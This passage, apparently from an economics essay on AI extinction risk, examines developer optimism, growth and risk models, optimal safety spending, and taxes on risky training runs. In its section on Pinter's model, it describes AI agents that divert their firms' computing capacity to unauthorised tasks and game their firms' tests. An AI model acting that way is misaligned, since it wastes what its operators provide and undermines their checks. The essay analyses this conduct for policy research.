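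A founder can reason in the same way. For example, one might think that the two companies already racing would each run a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, while their own new company would run only 5 percent. If all three were equally likely to finish first, the founder would expect the new company to lower the overall risk from 15 to 11.7 percent, ignoring the extra pressure a third racer adds. All three founders could think their own company is the safest, but at most one could be right. So worrying about AI does not protect a founder from the bias Van den Steen describes.

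### Who leaves and who invests

Departures can make a company more optimistic even if it hired without bias. Suppose its staff start with the same risk estimates as the field, spread evenly from 0 to 20 percent, and each year a quarter of those with estimates above 10 percent resign. If nobody replaces them and nobody changes their mind, the average estimate falls from 10 to 6.9 percent in five years.

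The known cases fit this only loosely. Coxon left because he thought OpenAI and Anthropic were both gambling with people's lives. SMARTmania reports that Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. Yet Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, gives an estimate of over 10 percent and has stayed. According to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI have not absorbed how much is at stake, while people at Anthropic understand it but are "locked in a race to get there first". If he is right, the more worried researchers may have gathered at Anthropic without slowing the industry.

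Investors also choose which developers grow. Those who doubt a private company usually can't bet against it, so the price reflects the views of the people who buy. If investors' valuations of a company were spread evenly from zero to $2 trillion, and it needed money from only a tenth of them, it could sell shares at a valuation of $1.8 trillion, although the average investor would think it worth $1 trillion. But these buyers are optimistic about profits and need no opinion about extinction. Nor have investors avoided worried founders. Anthropic raised $81 billion in a share sale whose documents warned of existential risk.

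Developers may also become optimistic after they join. *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) models people who enjoy looking forward to a good future and hold the beliefs that make them happiest overall, taking into account the bad decisions these beliefs cause. A little optimism makes them noticeably happier, while the loss from worse decisions is tiny. The loss would be even smaller for one employee among thousands, whose choices barely change the risk of extinction. If developers become optimistic in this way, hiring more worried people would help only until they became optimistic too.

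### Do developers simply know more?

An alternative explanation is that developers have better information, and they do have it about capabilities. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that asked experts how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026. The best published result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. METR, which runs the benchmark, added Anthropic's much stronger Mythos model only in May, as the survey was ending.

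But people with inside knowledge don't seem reassured by it. According to the Financial Express article *‘AI could kill all humans’*, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that internal results had made him more confident that progress could extend to AI that improves itself. Hubinger, who considers the risk from today's models low, said that researchers did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

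Different information also can't explain a disagreement that everybody knows about among fully rational people who started from the same beliefs, because each would treat the others' estimates as evidence. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014) recall this well-known theorem in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*. Altman and Amodei both have access to unpublished systems, yet their estimates are far apart. Unless the gap exists only because Amodei's estimate covers a broader outcome, they must have started from different beliefs or at least one of them is interpreting the evidence badly.

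### When the planner and the developer disagree about δ

This creates a problem for the theory, because a difference in beliefs about risk can look like a gap between private and social risk thresholds. Suppose a developer has the same 8 percent threshold as the planner, but puts the risk at 4 percent while the planner puts it at 10. The developer goes ahead and the planner would not. An observer who accepted the planner's estimate and saw only the developer's choices would infer that the developer had a threshold of up to 19 percent. Regulators would also struggle to set the right tax when firms' beliefs are hidden.

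Economists usually assume that the planner knows the true probability. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong object that a real planner has as much trouble telling which belief is correct as everyone else. They illustrate this with two economists who bet on what was inside a pillow. Joe was 90 percent sure that the filling was natural, and Bob was 90 percent sure that it was not. They had to cut the pillow open to find out. The loser would pay the winner $100, and the winner would replace the pillow for $50. Each expected to make $35, so by the usual standard the bet was good for both. But together they would be $50 poorer, whoever was right.

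Their solution is to judge a choice under every weighted average of people's beliefs. If the choice lowers total welfare under all of them, the planner can call it inefficient without knowing who is right. If it raises welfare under some and lowers it under others, the test is inconclusive. This happens in a variant of the story where Bob thinks the pillow is poisonous and removing it would be worth $100 to the public. Cutting it open is then worth $85 on average under Bob's belief but costs $35 on average under Joe's.

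The same test can be applied to AI by taking Altman's 2 percent and Amodei's 25 percent as the range of beliefs about extinction. With γ = 3 and 10 percent growth, Jones's threshold is 1.9 percent, so the gamble fails under every belief in the range. With γ = 2, infinite consumption and half the mortality, the threshold is 30.4 percent, so the gamble passes under every belief. A threshold of 7.1 percent falls inside the range, so the test gives no verdict. A wider range leaves more cases undecided. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates from below 0.01 percent, from Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, from Roman Yampolskiy, and almost every threshold lies between those two. Using the test therefore requires deciding which beliefs are reasonable, which is close to the judgement it was meant to avoid.

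Brunnermeier and colleagues also assume that the planner is sure some people's beliefs are distorted, for example by overconfidence. The people in Van den Steen's model are rational but start from different beliefs, so the case for overruling them is weaker. However, everyone involved in the pillow bet consented to it, which does not seem to be true of AI development. Kommersant's *Politico* (2026) reports that in a Politico poll of 2,100 American adults in September 2026, 48 percent wanted to pause the development of advanced AI and 31 percent wanted to continue. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that most of the national security experts it surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI.

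Brunnermeier and colleagues also suggest judging an externality by the belief of the person who causes it. This rule can reject even an optimist's project, because extinction is so large a loss. In the earlier example, the lives of all Americans were worth $3,400 trillion and a working system would bring gains of $100 trillion. A developer that put the risk at 4 percent would, by its own estimate, impose an expected loss of $136 trillion for an expected gain of $96 trillion. If it went ahead, it would be ignoring other people's losses, and the planner could condemn the choice without disputing the developer's estimate of the risk. At 2 percent, the project would pass, and the dispute would be entirely about δ.

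The test is most useful for races. Suppose two companies could each earn $5 billion developing a system at a normal pace, or each spend $1 billion extra on a race in which the winner takes the whole $10 billion. If each is 70 percent sure of winning, each expects $6 billion and chooses to race. Together they will earn $8 billion instead of $10 billion, whichever of them is right. Any extra danger from the race makes the result worse. The planner can therefore tell that the race is harmful without estimating δ, unless racing also brings forward benefits that the public values.

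## When private developers take too little risk

A company that hurries a useful technology to market collects only a small part of the benefit. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators had kept about 2 percent of the value they created since the late 1940s, with most of the rest going to their customers. A developer that received so little of the gain but bore all of the harm would have a lower threshold G/(G+L) than the planner.

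### Keeping 2 percent of the gain

In the earlier illustration, the planner's threshold was a 2.9 percent risk of failure. Suppose a firm would keep $2.2 trillion of the $100 trillion gain, and the law could somehow make it pay the full $3,400 trillion for the 340 million lives lost in a failure. Its threshold would be 2.2/3,402.2, or 0.065 percent. The firm would refuse a system with a 1 percent risk of failure, although society's expected gain of $99 trillion would exceed its expected loss of $34 trillion.

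Making developers bear every loss without increasing their share of the gains would therefore lead them to take too little risk instead of too much. The firm's threshold would match the planner's if the firm paid for 2.2 percent of the harm, or $220,000 per death. It would also match if the firm paid for all of the harm and received the other $97.8 trillion of the gain as a subsidy.

The firm is not too cautious about extinction, because it can lose only its assets. If it is worth $1 trillion, its threshold is 69 percent for any harm above $1 trillion. The illustrative table assumes that courts make the firm pay as much as it can.

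| Harm if the system fails | Planner's threshold | Firm's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 99% | 69% |
| $10 trillion | 91% | 69% |
| $45 trillion | 69% | 69% |
| $3,400 trillion | 2.9% | 69% |

The firm takes too little risk when the harm is below about $45 trillion, which corresponds to 4.5 million deaths, and too much when it is above that. The threshold is 45 times the firm's assets because the firm keeps about one forty-fifth of the gain. So a large developer could be too cautious about a system that might cause serious but survivable accidents and still take far too much risk with one that might kill everyone.

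Nordhaus's figure is an average over a whole economy and several decades, and a firm in a race may earn a much larger share of the value it adds. Suppose two firms would release nearly the same system a month apart, and the first takes the whole $2.2 trillion. If the $100 trillion benefit is spread over 40 years, society gains only about $0.2 trillion from having the system a month sooner. The winner earns about ten times what its speed is worth to society, because most of its prize is profit that the other firm would have made. Without a close rival, a firm that keeps 2 percent of the gain earns far less than its speed is worth to society, and counts very little of the cost of delay to people now alive.

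### How faster growth can lower total risk

Slow development can also be dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that each level of technology carries a yearly risk of catastrophe for as long as humanity stays at that level. Nuclear weapons, for instance, are dangerous every year they exist. Under this assumption, moving through a dangerous level faster lowers the total risk. For example, a yearly risk of 0.1 percent adds up to 9.5 percent over 100 years, but only to 4.9 percent if technology advances twice as fast and the danger lasts 50 years.

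Faster development helps only if later levels of technology are safer. If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, a catastrophe eventually happens at any pace. Stopping doesn't help either, because today's risk would continue forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that returning to the technology of 1924 would mostly make humanity repeat the nuclear standoffs of the past century.

To explain why later levels might be safer, they add a planner. Technology allows consumption of up to A, and the planner chooses the share x that people actually consume and gives up the rest for safety. The yearly risk is

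δ = δ₀ · A^α · x^β

where δ₀ is a constant, α measures how much new technology adds to the danger, and β measures how much giving up consumption reduces it. While people are poor, the planner lets them consume everything (x = 1), and the risk rises with technology. As people get richer, the value of a year of life rises, so the planner gives up a growing share and the risk eventually falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the idea that pollution first rises and then falls as countries develop.

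In the main example, γ is 1.5 and technology grows by 2 percent a year. The yearly risk of catastrophe is about 0.1 percent today and rises for about 25 more years before it falls. Humanity has a 65 percent chance of avoiding a catastrophe forever. A sudden ten-year leap in all technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

That gain is small, so a planner who cared only about survival would accept a one-time extinction risk of at most 1.1 percent in return for the ten-year leap. If AI instead removed every other danger at once, the same planner would accept a risk of up to 35 percent. In an otherwise safe world, this planner would accept no risk.

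Companies earn nothing for lowering the risk that later generations face, so a developer that paid for all of its accidents would have too little reason to hurry. But in the earlier illustrations, a developer that can lose only its assets already accepts risks well above 35 percent. Counting the benefit to later generations would raise the risk the planner accepts, but not above the developer's level.

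### What the growth result requires

In the model, policy can save humanity without ending consumption altogether only if β is larger than α. That condition holds if the yearly risk would fall when people kept their consumption constant and spent all the gains from new technology on safety.

Risk aversion γ also has to be above 1. With γ = 1, the yearly risk falls so slowly that the cumulative risk grows without limit and a catastrophe is eventually certain. With γ below 1, the yearly risk settles at a constant level. Elminejad and colleagues found an average γ of about 1 in economics, and the result fails at γ = 1.

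Somebody must also impose the safety measures. A developer that can lose no more than its assets has no reason to give up more consumption as everyone else's lives become more valuable. If nobody imposed the measures (x = 1 forever), the yearly risk in the example would keep growing by 2 percent a year, and there would be an even chance of a catastrophe within about 135 years. If technology grew by 4 percent a year instead, there would be an even chance within about 84 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that sufficiently extreme policy failures can make faster growth more dangerous.

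Wealth may not be enough to prevent such failures. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an early draft, a commenter objected that countries afraid of being conquered may spend on dangerous technology no matter how rich they are. Growiec and Prettner make a similar point about poor coordination. They add that an AI's values could become fixed before people realise how much risk consumption creates, so people might never adopt the safety measures.

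The philosopher David Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument that today's danger is temporary, according to a forum summary of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*. But he objected that the early draft tied risk to consumption, when the worst dangers probably come from new technology. The 2024 version ties risk directly to technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe it withstands his criticism.

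A more serious problem for AI is that the result concerns a balanced acceleration, in which safety technology and everything else that affects the risk speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety improves on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology accelerates. If the yearly risk starts at 1 percent, their formula gives a total risk of 2 percent when technology grows with the square root of time, but a certain catastrophe when it grows with time to the power of 1.5. An AI company that speeds up its own models without speeding up the defences against them is closer to this example than to a balanced acceleration.

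Some dangers also come from developing a technology rather than from having it. If each new experiment carries a fixed risk, doing the experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk, though never doing them would avoid it. If running several experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after another, faster growth increases the risk from experiments. In the illustration below, the dangerous period ends once technology has grown about sevenfold. The existing technology carries a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, and experiments add 0.025 percentage points a year when growth is 2 percent. The risk from experiments quadruples each time the growth rate doubles.

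| Growth per year | Length of dangerous period | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 years | 19% |
| 2% | 100 years | 12% |
| 4% | 50 years | 10% |
| 10% | 20 years | 13% |
| 30% | 7 years | 32% |

The safest growth rate here is 4 percent. In the 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually positive and "may easily be high", and that below it faster growth improves both consumption and safety. But a positive safest rate doesn't show that the present rate is below it, and it shows even less about the 10 or 30 percent that economists consider for advanced AI. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, therefore goes too far when it says that risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun" and takes the paper to show this.

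### Why one sector invests too much

In Pinter's model of AI agents that misuse their firms' computing capacity, market prices can raise or lower private investment. An agent values both the firm's profit and its own score on an unauthorised task, and each extra unit of capacity spent on the task adds less to the score than the one before.

Falling wages limit the misuse. When agents across the economy do less useful work, firms need fewer people to work alongside them, so wages fall and the remaining useful work becomes more profitable. The risk of a disaster weakens this effect, because a disaster would destroy part of the profit without lowering the agent's score.

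When all firms in a one-sector economy add capacity, they cause three effects that no single investor counts:

- Useful work expands and firms compete for the same workers, so wages rise. Useful work becomes less profitable, and agents misuse more of the new capacity.
- The extra misuse makes a disaster more likely. Agents can then expect less profit from useful work, which leads to still more misuse.
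- People face a higher chance of losing part of their income.

In Pinter's example, the market installs one unit of capacity, but the best amount for society is about 0.86. At one unit, each additional unit of capacity would cost 0.200 and benefit society by only 0.141 at the margin.

The result holds only if the feedback between risk and misuse is not too strong. With one set of parameter values, Pinter finds three possible outcomes, in which agents misuse about 3, 35 or 87 percent of capacity. The argument for cutting capacity holds in the lowest and the highest. In the middle one, slightly more capacity would help, but the economy would be unlikely to stay there, because small errors in expectations would grow.

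Firms can also spend too much on checking their agents. If every firm pays for tests that are harder to game, useful work expands and wages rise, so each owner gains less than planned. Without the risk of a shared disaster, a small coordinated cut in checking would make people better off. With that risk, the cut could make them better or worse off. But moving a little money from capacity to checking helps, because useful output stays about the same while misuse falls.

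### Why another sector may invest too little

Pinter then divides the economy into two sectors, which he illustrates with software and consumer devices. If device makers install more capacity, they produce more devices, so software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. Useful work in software becomes more profitable, and the software agents shift some of their capacity back to that work. Device makers receive no reward for this improvement, so they may invest too little.

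In his numerical example, the agents misuse 61 percent of capacity in the first sector and 0.25 percent in the second. An extra unit of capacity in the first sector raises total misuse by 0.634 units and lowers welfare by 0.066. An extra unit in the second lowers total misuse by 0.021 units and raises welfare by 0.011. About 94 percent of that welfare gain comes from the effect on prices, and very little comes from the lower risk.

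Pinter also tries 27 combinations of the weights that agents give to the score. Extra capacity in the second sector helps in 25 of them. It lowers total misuse in 14 of those 25 and raises it in the other 11, where the benefit from better prices outweighs the harm from the added risk.

The effects of a charge on computing capacity therefore depend on who pays it. The table shows the effects of a small charge, per unit of the charge, when the government returns the money to households.

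| Who pays | Change in total misuse | Change in welfare |
|---|---|---|
| First sector only | −0.279 | +0.029 |
| Second sector only | +0.024 | −0.007 |
| Both sectors | −0.256 | +0.022 |

A small charge on both sectors raises welfare in all 27 combinations, so a regulator who can't tell the sectors apart could still improve on the market. But the gain is small. A charge equal to a tenth of the average marginal cost of installing capacity would be worth as much as 0.047 percent more consumption.

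The case for more capacity in the second sector holds only if the two goods are hard to substitute for each other. With labour's weight in production at 0.4, as in the example, that case disappears once the elasticity of substitution reaches 3.5. Pinter has no data on how much capacity real agents misuse. He asked four AI models for plausible values in the one-sector version, and their central answers imply that agents misuse between 1 and 7 percent of capacity, with a chance of disaster between 0.1 and 1.3 percent.

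In Pinter's two-sector example, a disaster destroys half of the economy's output but kills nobody. Risk would matter much more if the disaster were extinction. In Jones's formula with γ = 1, losing half of a year's consumption lowers utility by 0.69 units, while losing the year of life itself lowers it by 6, about nine times as much, even before counting later years. In the 14 combinations where extra capacity lowers total misuse, the possibility of extinction would probably strengthen the case for adding it. In the other 11, the added risk could easily outweigh the gain from prices.

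Limited liability would change less, because the owners in this model already give the disaster little weight when they invest. Their profits are smaller after a disaster, but each dollar is worth more to them in the same proportion, so neither the size nor the probability of the disaster affects the value they place on future profits. The second sector's underinvestment doesn't depend on liability, because it comes from a benefit to another sector that nobody pays for. But the agents in the second sector rarely misbehave, and in the same example the firms with more dangerous agents still invest too much.

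## How much safety spending the models call for

A firm whose AI agents misbehave can use them less or pay to make them safer. Jones (2025) assumes that somebody will develop advanced AI and asks how much a society should spend to make it less dangerous.

### The spending rule

In the model, an average American divides an income of y between consumption c and safety spending x. At the end of a period of several years, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as spending rises. If it doesn't, the person enjoys a future worth V, already discounted to today. The person chooses x to maximise

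u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x))·V

An extra dollar for safety costs u′(c) in lost utility and raises the chance of reaching the future by −δ′(x). The person keeps spending until the two sides balance:

u′(c) = −δ′(x)·V

To turn this into a share of income, Jones uses the elasticity η, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. With s as the share of income that goes to safety, the condition becomes

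s/(1−s) = η · δ · V/(u′(c)·c)

The right side is the product of the effect of spending on the risk, the risk, and the value of the person's remaining life in years of consumption. A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 a year.

For a lower bound, Jones sets η at 0.01 and δ at 1 percent, so spending 1 percent more would cut the risk only from 1 percent to 0.9999 percent. The product 0.01 × 1% × 180 is 1.8 percent, which he takes as a share of gross domestic product (GDP).

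The first two numbers are guesses. In a January 2025 draft, Jones wrote that spending at least this much was "likely optimal", which he changed to "could be optimal" by March. His July 2025 slides reach the same 1.8 percent with an η of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1 percent. Using the lower guess for each would have given 0.18 percent.

### The full model

To get a more exact answer, Jones assumes that spending can remove only part of the risk and that each extra dollar removes less than the one before. In his baseline, the risk is 1 percent without any spending, and half of it is removable. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, lowering the risk to 0.75 percent. The baseline also assumes that the risk arrives after ten years, that γ is 2, and that the planner gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the planner spends 15.8 percent of GDP on safety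 every year for ten years.

| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP each year | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
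| Planner counts one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

More effective spending can also reduce the best amount to spend. If spending a year's GDP removed 80 percent of the removable risk, the best share would fall to 12.5 percent, because less money would be needed.

Because the right inputs are unknown, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the share of that risk that spending could remove from 0 to 100 percent, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger from 5 to 20 years. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent. When he let the initial risk range up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP.

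These percentages describe the ranges Jones chose and do not measure how likely each answer is to be right. A real planner would also have to choose one amount without knowing which simulation matches the world, and the average of the best amounts across simulations may not be the best choice.

The planner spends nothing when even the first dollar saves less than a dollar's worth of life. In Jones's formula, this happens if the initial risk is below about 0.24 percent, if less than about 12 percent of that risk is removable, or if spending a year's GDP would remove less than about 15 percent of the removable part. Each cutoff applies when the other inputs are at their baseline values.

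### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones puts such large amounts in perspective by comparing them with the pandemic. Covid-19 killed about 0.3 percent of the population, and the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP as people stayed home and businesses closed. If AI is at least as dangerous, a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile. Jones, Hall and Klenow estimated in 2020 that society would have paid 28 percent of GDP to avoid the pandemic.

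Jones grants that the pandemic was short and that nobody knows whether 4 percent was the right amount. The 0.3 percent also counts people who died despite the lost output, so the comparison shows what Americans gave up but not how much risk they avoided. In *Existential AI risk* (2025), the economist Judith Chevalier adds that people who stayed at home mostly protected themselves. Someone who pays to prevent extinction protects everybody, including those who pay nothing.

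### Why the yearly figures look too high

The baseline result doesn't fit Jones's own estimate of what safety is worth. He points out that a person whose life is worth $10 million should pay up to $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. GDP per person is about $85,000, so the baseline planner's spending of 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person. That is more than it would be worth to remove the whole risk, and it removes only a third of it.

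The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures the value of life in years of consumption but income in ten-year periods, so a life should be worth 18 periods of consumption, not 180.

Correcting this has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. With a risk of 1 percent, the baseline planner would spend nothing, because the first dollar would save only about 42 cents' worth of life. Spending would become worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4 percent. It would reach 8.3 percent of GDP a year at a risk of 5 percent and 15.8 percent at 10 percent. In the simulations with risks of up to 2 percent, a rough calculation suggests that optimal spending would be zero in more than four fifths of cases.

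The large spending figures therefore hold for a planner who accepts the AI researchers' median risk estimates of 5 or 10 percent. At the 1 percent risk that Jones uses, they hold only if the planner also cares about future people. Counting one future generation as large as the present one would justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year at that risk.

The same correction applies to the lower bound of 1.8 percent. It is a share of one year's consumption, about $1,000 per person or $340 billion nationally. Spread over ten years, that would be $34 billion a year, or about 0.1 percent of GDP.

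In slides from August 2025, Jones made a more modest claim, that spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, or about $100 billion, is "straightforward to justify". At the earlier figure of $3,400 trillion for all American lives, $100 billion is worth spending if it lowers the risk by at least 0.003 percentage points. In his baseline, it would lower the risk by only about 0.001 points, which is too little. With an initial risk of 5 percent, it would lower the risk by nearly 0.006 points, well above the amount needed.

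### Why private spending falls short without a race

Jones's planner pays for everyone's safety and counts everyone's life, whereas a company that pays for safety research counts only its own stake, even if it has no rivals. Economists call such research a public good, like street lighting, because people benefit from it whether or not they helped pay for it.

A made-up example illustrates the shortfall. Suppose the risk of extinction is 5 percent without safety research. Spending $10 billion on research cuts the risk to half its original level, $20 billion to a third, $30 billion to a quarter, and so on. The firm in the earlier illustrations has $6 trillion at stake, counting both its expected profit and its own value. It would spend $45 billion and leave a risk of 0.9 percent. Society has $3,500 trillion at stake and would spend about $1.3 trillion, leaving a risk of 0.04 percent. Spread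 over ten years, society's spending would be $131 billion a year, or about 0.4 percent of US GDP.

Two firms that each have $6 trillion at stake and can use each other's findings will spend $45 billion on safety between them, the same as one firm would alone. Total spending doesn't rise because each dollar one firm spends makes the other's next dollar less useful.

This also limits what a regulator can achieve by making firms spend a minimum amount on safety.

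| Rule | First firm spends | Second firm spends | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $22 billion | $22 billion | 0.9% |
| First firm must spend $35 billion | $35 billion | $10 billion | 0.9% |
| Each firm must spend $100 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion | 0.24% |

Requiring only one firm to spend more on safety shifts the cost to that firm without raising total spending, because the other firm cuts its own spending by the same amount. To raise the total, a rule has to cover every firm and require more than the firms would together spend without it.

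A regulator could set the minimum as a share of revenue. To raise $131 billion a year, the share would have to be 66 percent if the industry earned $200 billion and 13 percent if it earned $1 trillion. A fixed share would therefore raise the least money while the industry is small, and AI might become dangerous before revenue grows. A minimum set as a share of computing power would track the scale of development more closely, but it would also slow development, because a chip that runs safety experiments can't train a stronger model at the same time. Even devoting a quarter of all computing power to safety may leave most of the danger in place, as Gan's race model showed.

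Neither kind of share gives firms a reason to spend the money well. Once the two firms have spent $200 billion, another dollar of safety research is worth about $40 to society but only 7 cents to either firm. Each would gain by relabelling ordinary product testing as safety research, or by choosing the projects it finds easiest. A firm might also keep its findings secret, so that its research no longer protected everyone. A mandate would need auditors who can recognise useful research, and it would have to require firms to publish their findings.

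### What companies, governments and charities spend

Charities publish the clearest figures. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organisation, the field's largest charitable funder, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August.

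The *AI safety funder bulletin*, an online digest for grant seekers, lists the main charitable funders. Its figures total roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, but many are best guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another.

The evidence on companies is much weaker. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) counts staff instead of money and compares the investment in safety roles to a "rounding error". According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she found that about 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI (3.4 percent) worked full-time on safety. Mentat warns that the count does not clearly define safety work.

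Publications are no better a guide. *How much of AI labs research is safety*, an analysis on LessWrong, used a language model to classify the labs' research based on titles. It cautions against comparing Google DeepMind with OpenAI and Anthropic, because adding a paper to an index is different from putting a post on a company's front page.

If each of Olson's 373 people cost $2 million a year in pay and computing power, which is a guess, the four companies would spend about $750 million a year. Government spending is harder to total, but Chevalier wrote in September 2025 that the US Congress and President were reducing spending on AI risk.

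The charities and the four companies would then spend about $2.5 billion in 2026. That is less than a tenth of the corrected lower bound of $34 billion a year and about 2 percent of the planner's $131 billion in the example. Missing items could double the total, but it would still be far below both amounts. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that Jones still recommends at least 1 percent of US GDP, more than $310 billion a year, and considers the right amount "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The comparison supports his view that spending should rise, but how much it should rise depends on what the money would achieve.

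### What would the money buy?

Nobody has measured how much safety spending reduces the risk of extinction. Jones lists this as an open question at the end of his July 2025 slides. His assumption that spending a year's GDP on safety would cut the risk by a quarter is only a starting point, and the amount of spending his model calls for is very sensitive to it.

The field may also be too small to use a sudden large increase in funding. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, an online survey of organisations, counts about 620 full-time technical researchers, so $100 billion would come to about $161 million each. Staff at Coefficient Giving say in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they have had no good applications to fill many critical gaps, and that finding people to fill them takes far more staff time per dollar. This suggests that spending has to grow over several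 years, which is a reason to start early if the danger may be only ten years away.

In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questions whether safety is a separate thing that society can buy. He notes that most proposals for reducing the risk would also change how fast AI develops. He compares AI with climate change, where the trends are more predictable and the disasters more concrete, and where the United States spends 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP on prevention. Gans goes further, saying that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI improvement dramatically.

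If Gans is right, people get safety by giving up growth. Jones's formula could still apply, because it covers any sacrifice of consumption, and most of the Covid-19 sacrifice was also lost output. But a society could then be far below the recommended share even if it had no useful research to fund.

### The lower value of life in asteroid defence

Jones assumes that a society would pay as much per life to prevent extinction as people pay to avoid small risks to themselves. Chevalier tests this assumption against what the United States has paid for protection from asteroids, which could also kill everyone. In 2022, NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid and changed its path.

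She puts the yearly chance of an asteroid destroying the United States, or a substantial part of it, at 2.4 in a million, and guesses that the programme has halved it. Over ten years, that reduces the risk by 12 in a million, which saves about 4,100 lives on average among 340 million Americans. The programme has cost at most $3 billion, so the government paid about $0.75 million per life. Jones values a life at $7.5 million, based on the 30 years that a 40-year-old would have left after a decade.

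With a value ten times lower, the corrected model would call for no spending unless the risk were above about 24 percent. But the asteroid figure is probably too low. Almost half the danger in Chevalier's estimate comes from asteroids that could destroy one city, but her calculation counts each as if it killed all Americans. Leaving them out raises the figure to about $1.2 million. She also assumes that each dollar bought the same amount of safety. If later dollars would have bought less, the government may have stopped spending because the best projects had run out.

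A government's spending may also differ from what its citizens want. Chevalier cites a 2023 survey in which 60 percent of American adults wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's top priority and only 9 percent opposed it. She accepts that Jones may be right about what society should spend, but her evidence suggests that governments will spend far too little, especially when voters can't judge whether the danger is real.

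Other countries also have a reason to let the United States pay. Outside the United States, only Europe, which spent about $398 million on a follow-up mission, spends a meaningful amount on asteroid defence. The problem could be worse for AI because, unlike with asteroids, one country's precautions could increase the danger from others. Chevalier warns that if the United States limited its own AI development, countries with more to gain from quick growth might take more risk in response.

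### Does expecting extinction make people less willing to prevent it?

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) gives a further reason for low spending. In its model, a selfish person discounts the future by their own yearly risk of death plus the yearly risk of extinction. For someone who cares about their descendants as much as about themselves, births offset deaths, as in Jones's richer model. If births and deaths balance, only the risk of extinction remains, because having more children doesn't protect a family against it.

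A higher estimate of extinction risk therefore leads even devoted parents to give less weight to future benefits, including those of projects to prevent extinction. Growiec and Prettner call this a paradox, because greater danger weakens the incentive to remove it.

The effect depends on what a safety project does. The illustrative figures below use a discount rate of 2 percent, not counting extinction risk. They give the gain from permanently lowering the yearly extinction risk, measured in years of present well-being.

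| Yearly extinction risk | Gain from cutting it by 0.1 points | Gain from halving it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| 2% | 0.6 | 8.3 |
| 4% | 0.3 | 8.3 |
| 10% | 0.07 | 6.0 |

A project that reduces the risk by a fixed amount becomes less valuable as the risk grows, as in the paradox. A project that halves the risk becomes more valuable as the risk grows, until the yearly risk is well above the discount rate. In Jones's model, the risk occurs only once and spending removes a share of it, so a higher risk always raises the optimal amount of spending.

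Growiec and Prettner recognise an exception. People who believe that a particular measure would work expect to live longer, which makes them more patient again. The paradox is therefore strongest when people have little confidence in safety spending.

It is less convincing as an explanation of today's low spending. Growiec and Prettner observe that governments mostly act as if the risk were zero, and people can't become impatient because of a danger they don't believe in. They also cite a review of experiments in which people discounted the future by about 33 percent a year on average. Added to a rate that high, an extra percentage point for extinction risk would hardly change what people are willing to pay.

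## Taxes and liability as ways to close the gap

A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, is set equal to the harm an activity does to others, so whoever decides on the activity has to count that harm. Such a tax changes what a developer gains by taking a risk, while public money can fund more safety research but leaves that gain unchanged.

Suppose a step in AI development, such as a large training run, raises the probability of extinction by Δδ. The ideal tax on that step is

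tax = Δδ × number of lives × value of a life

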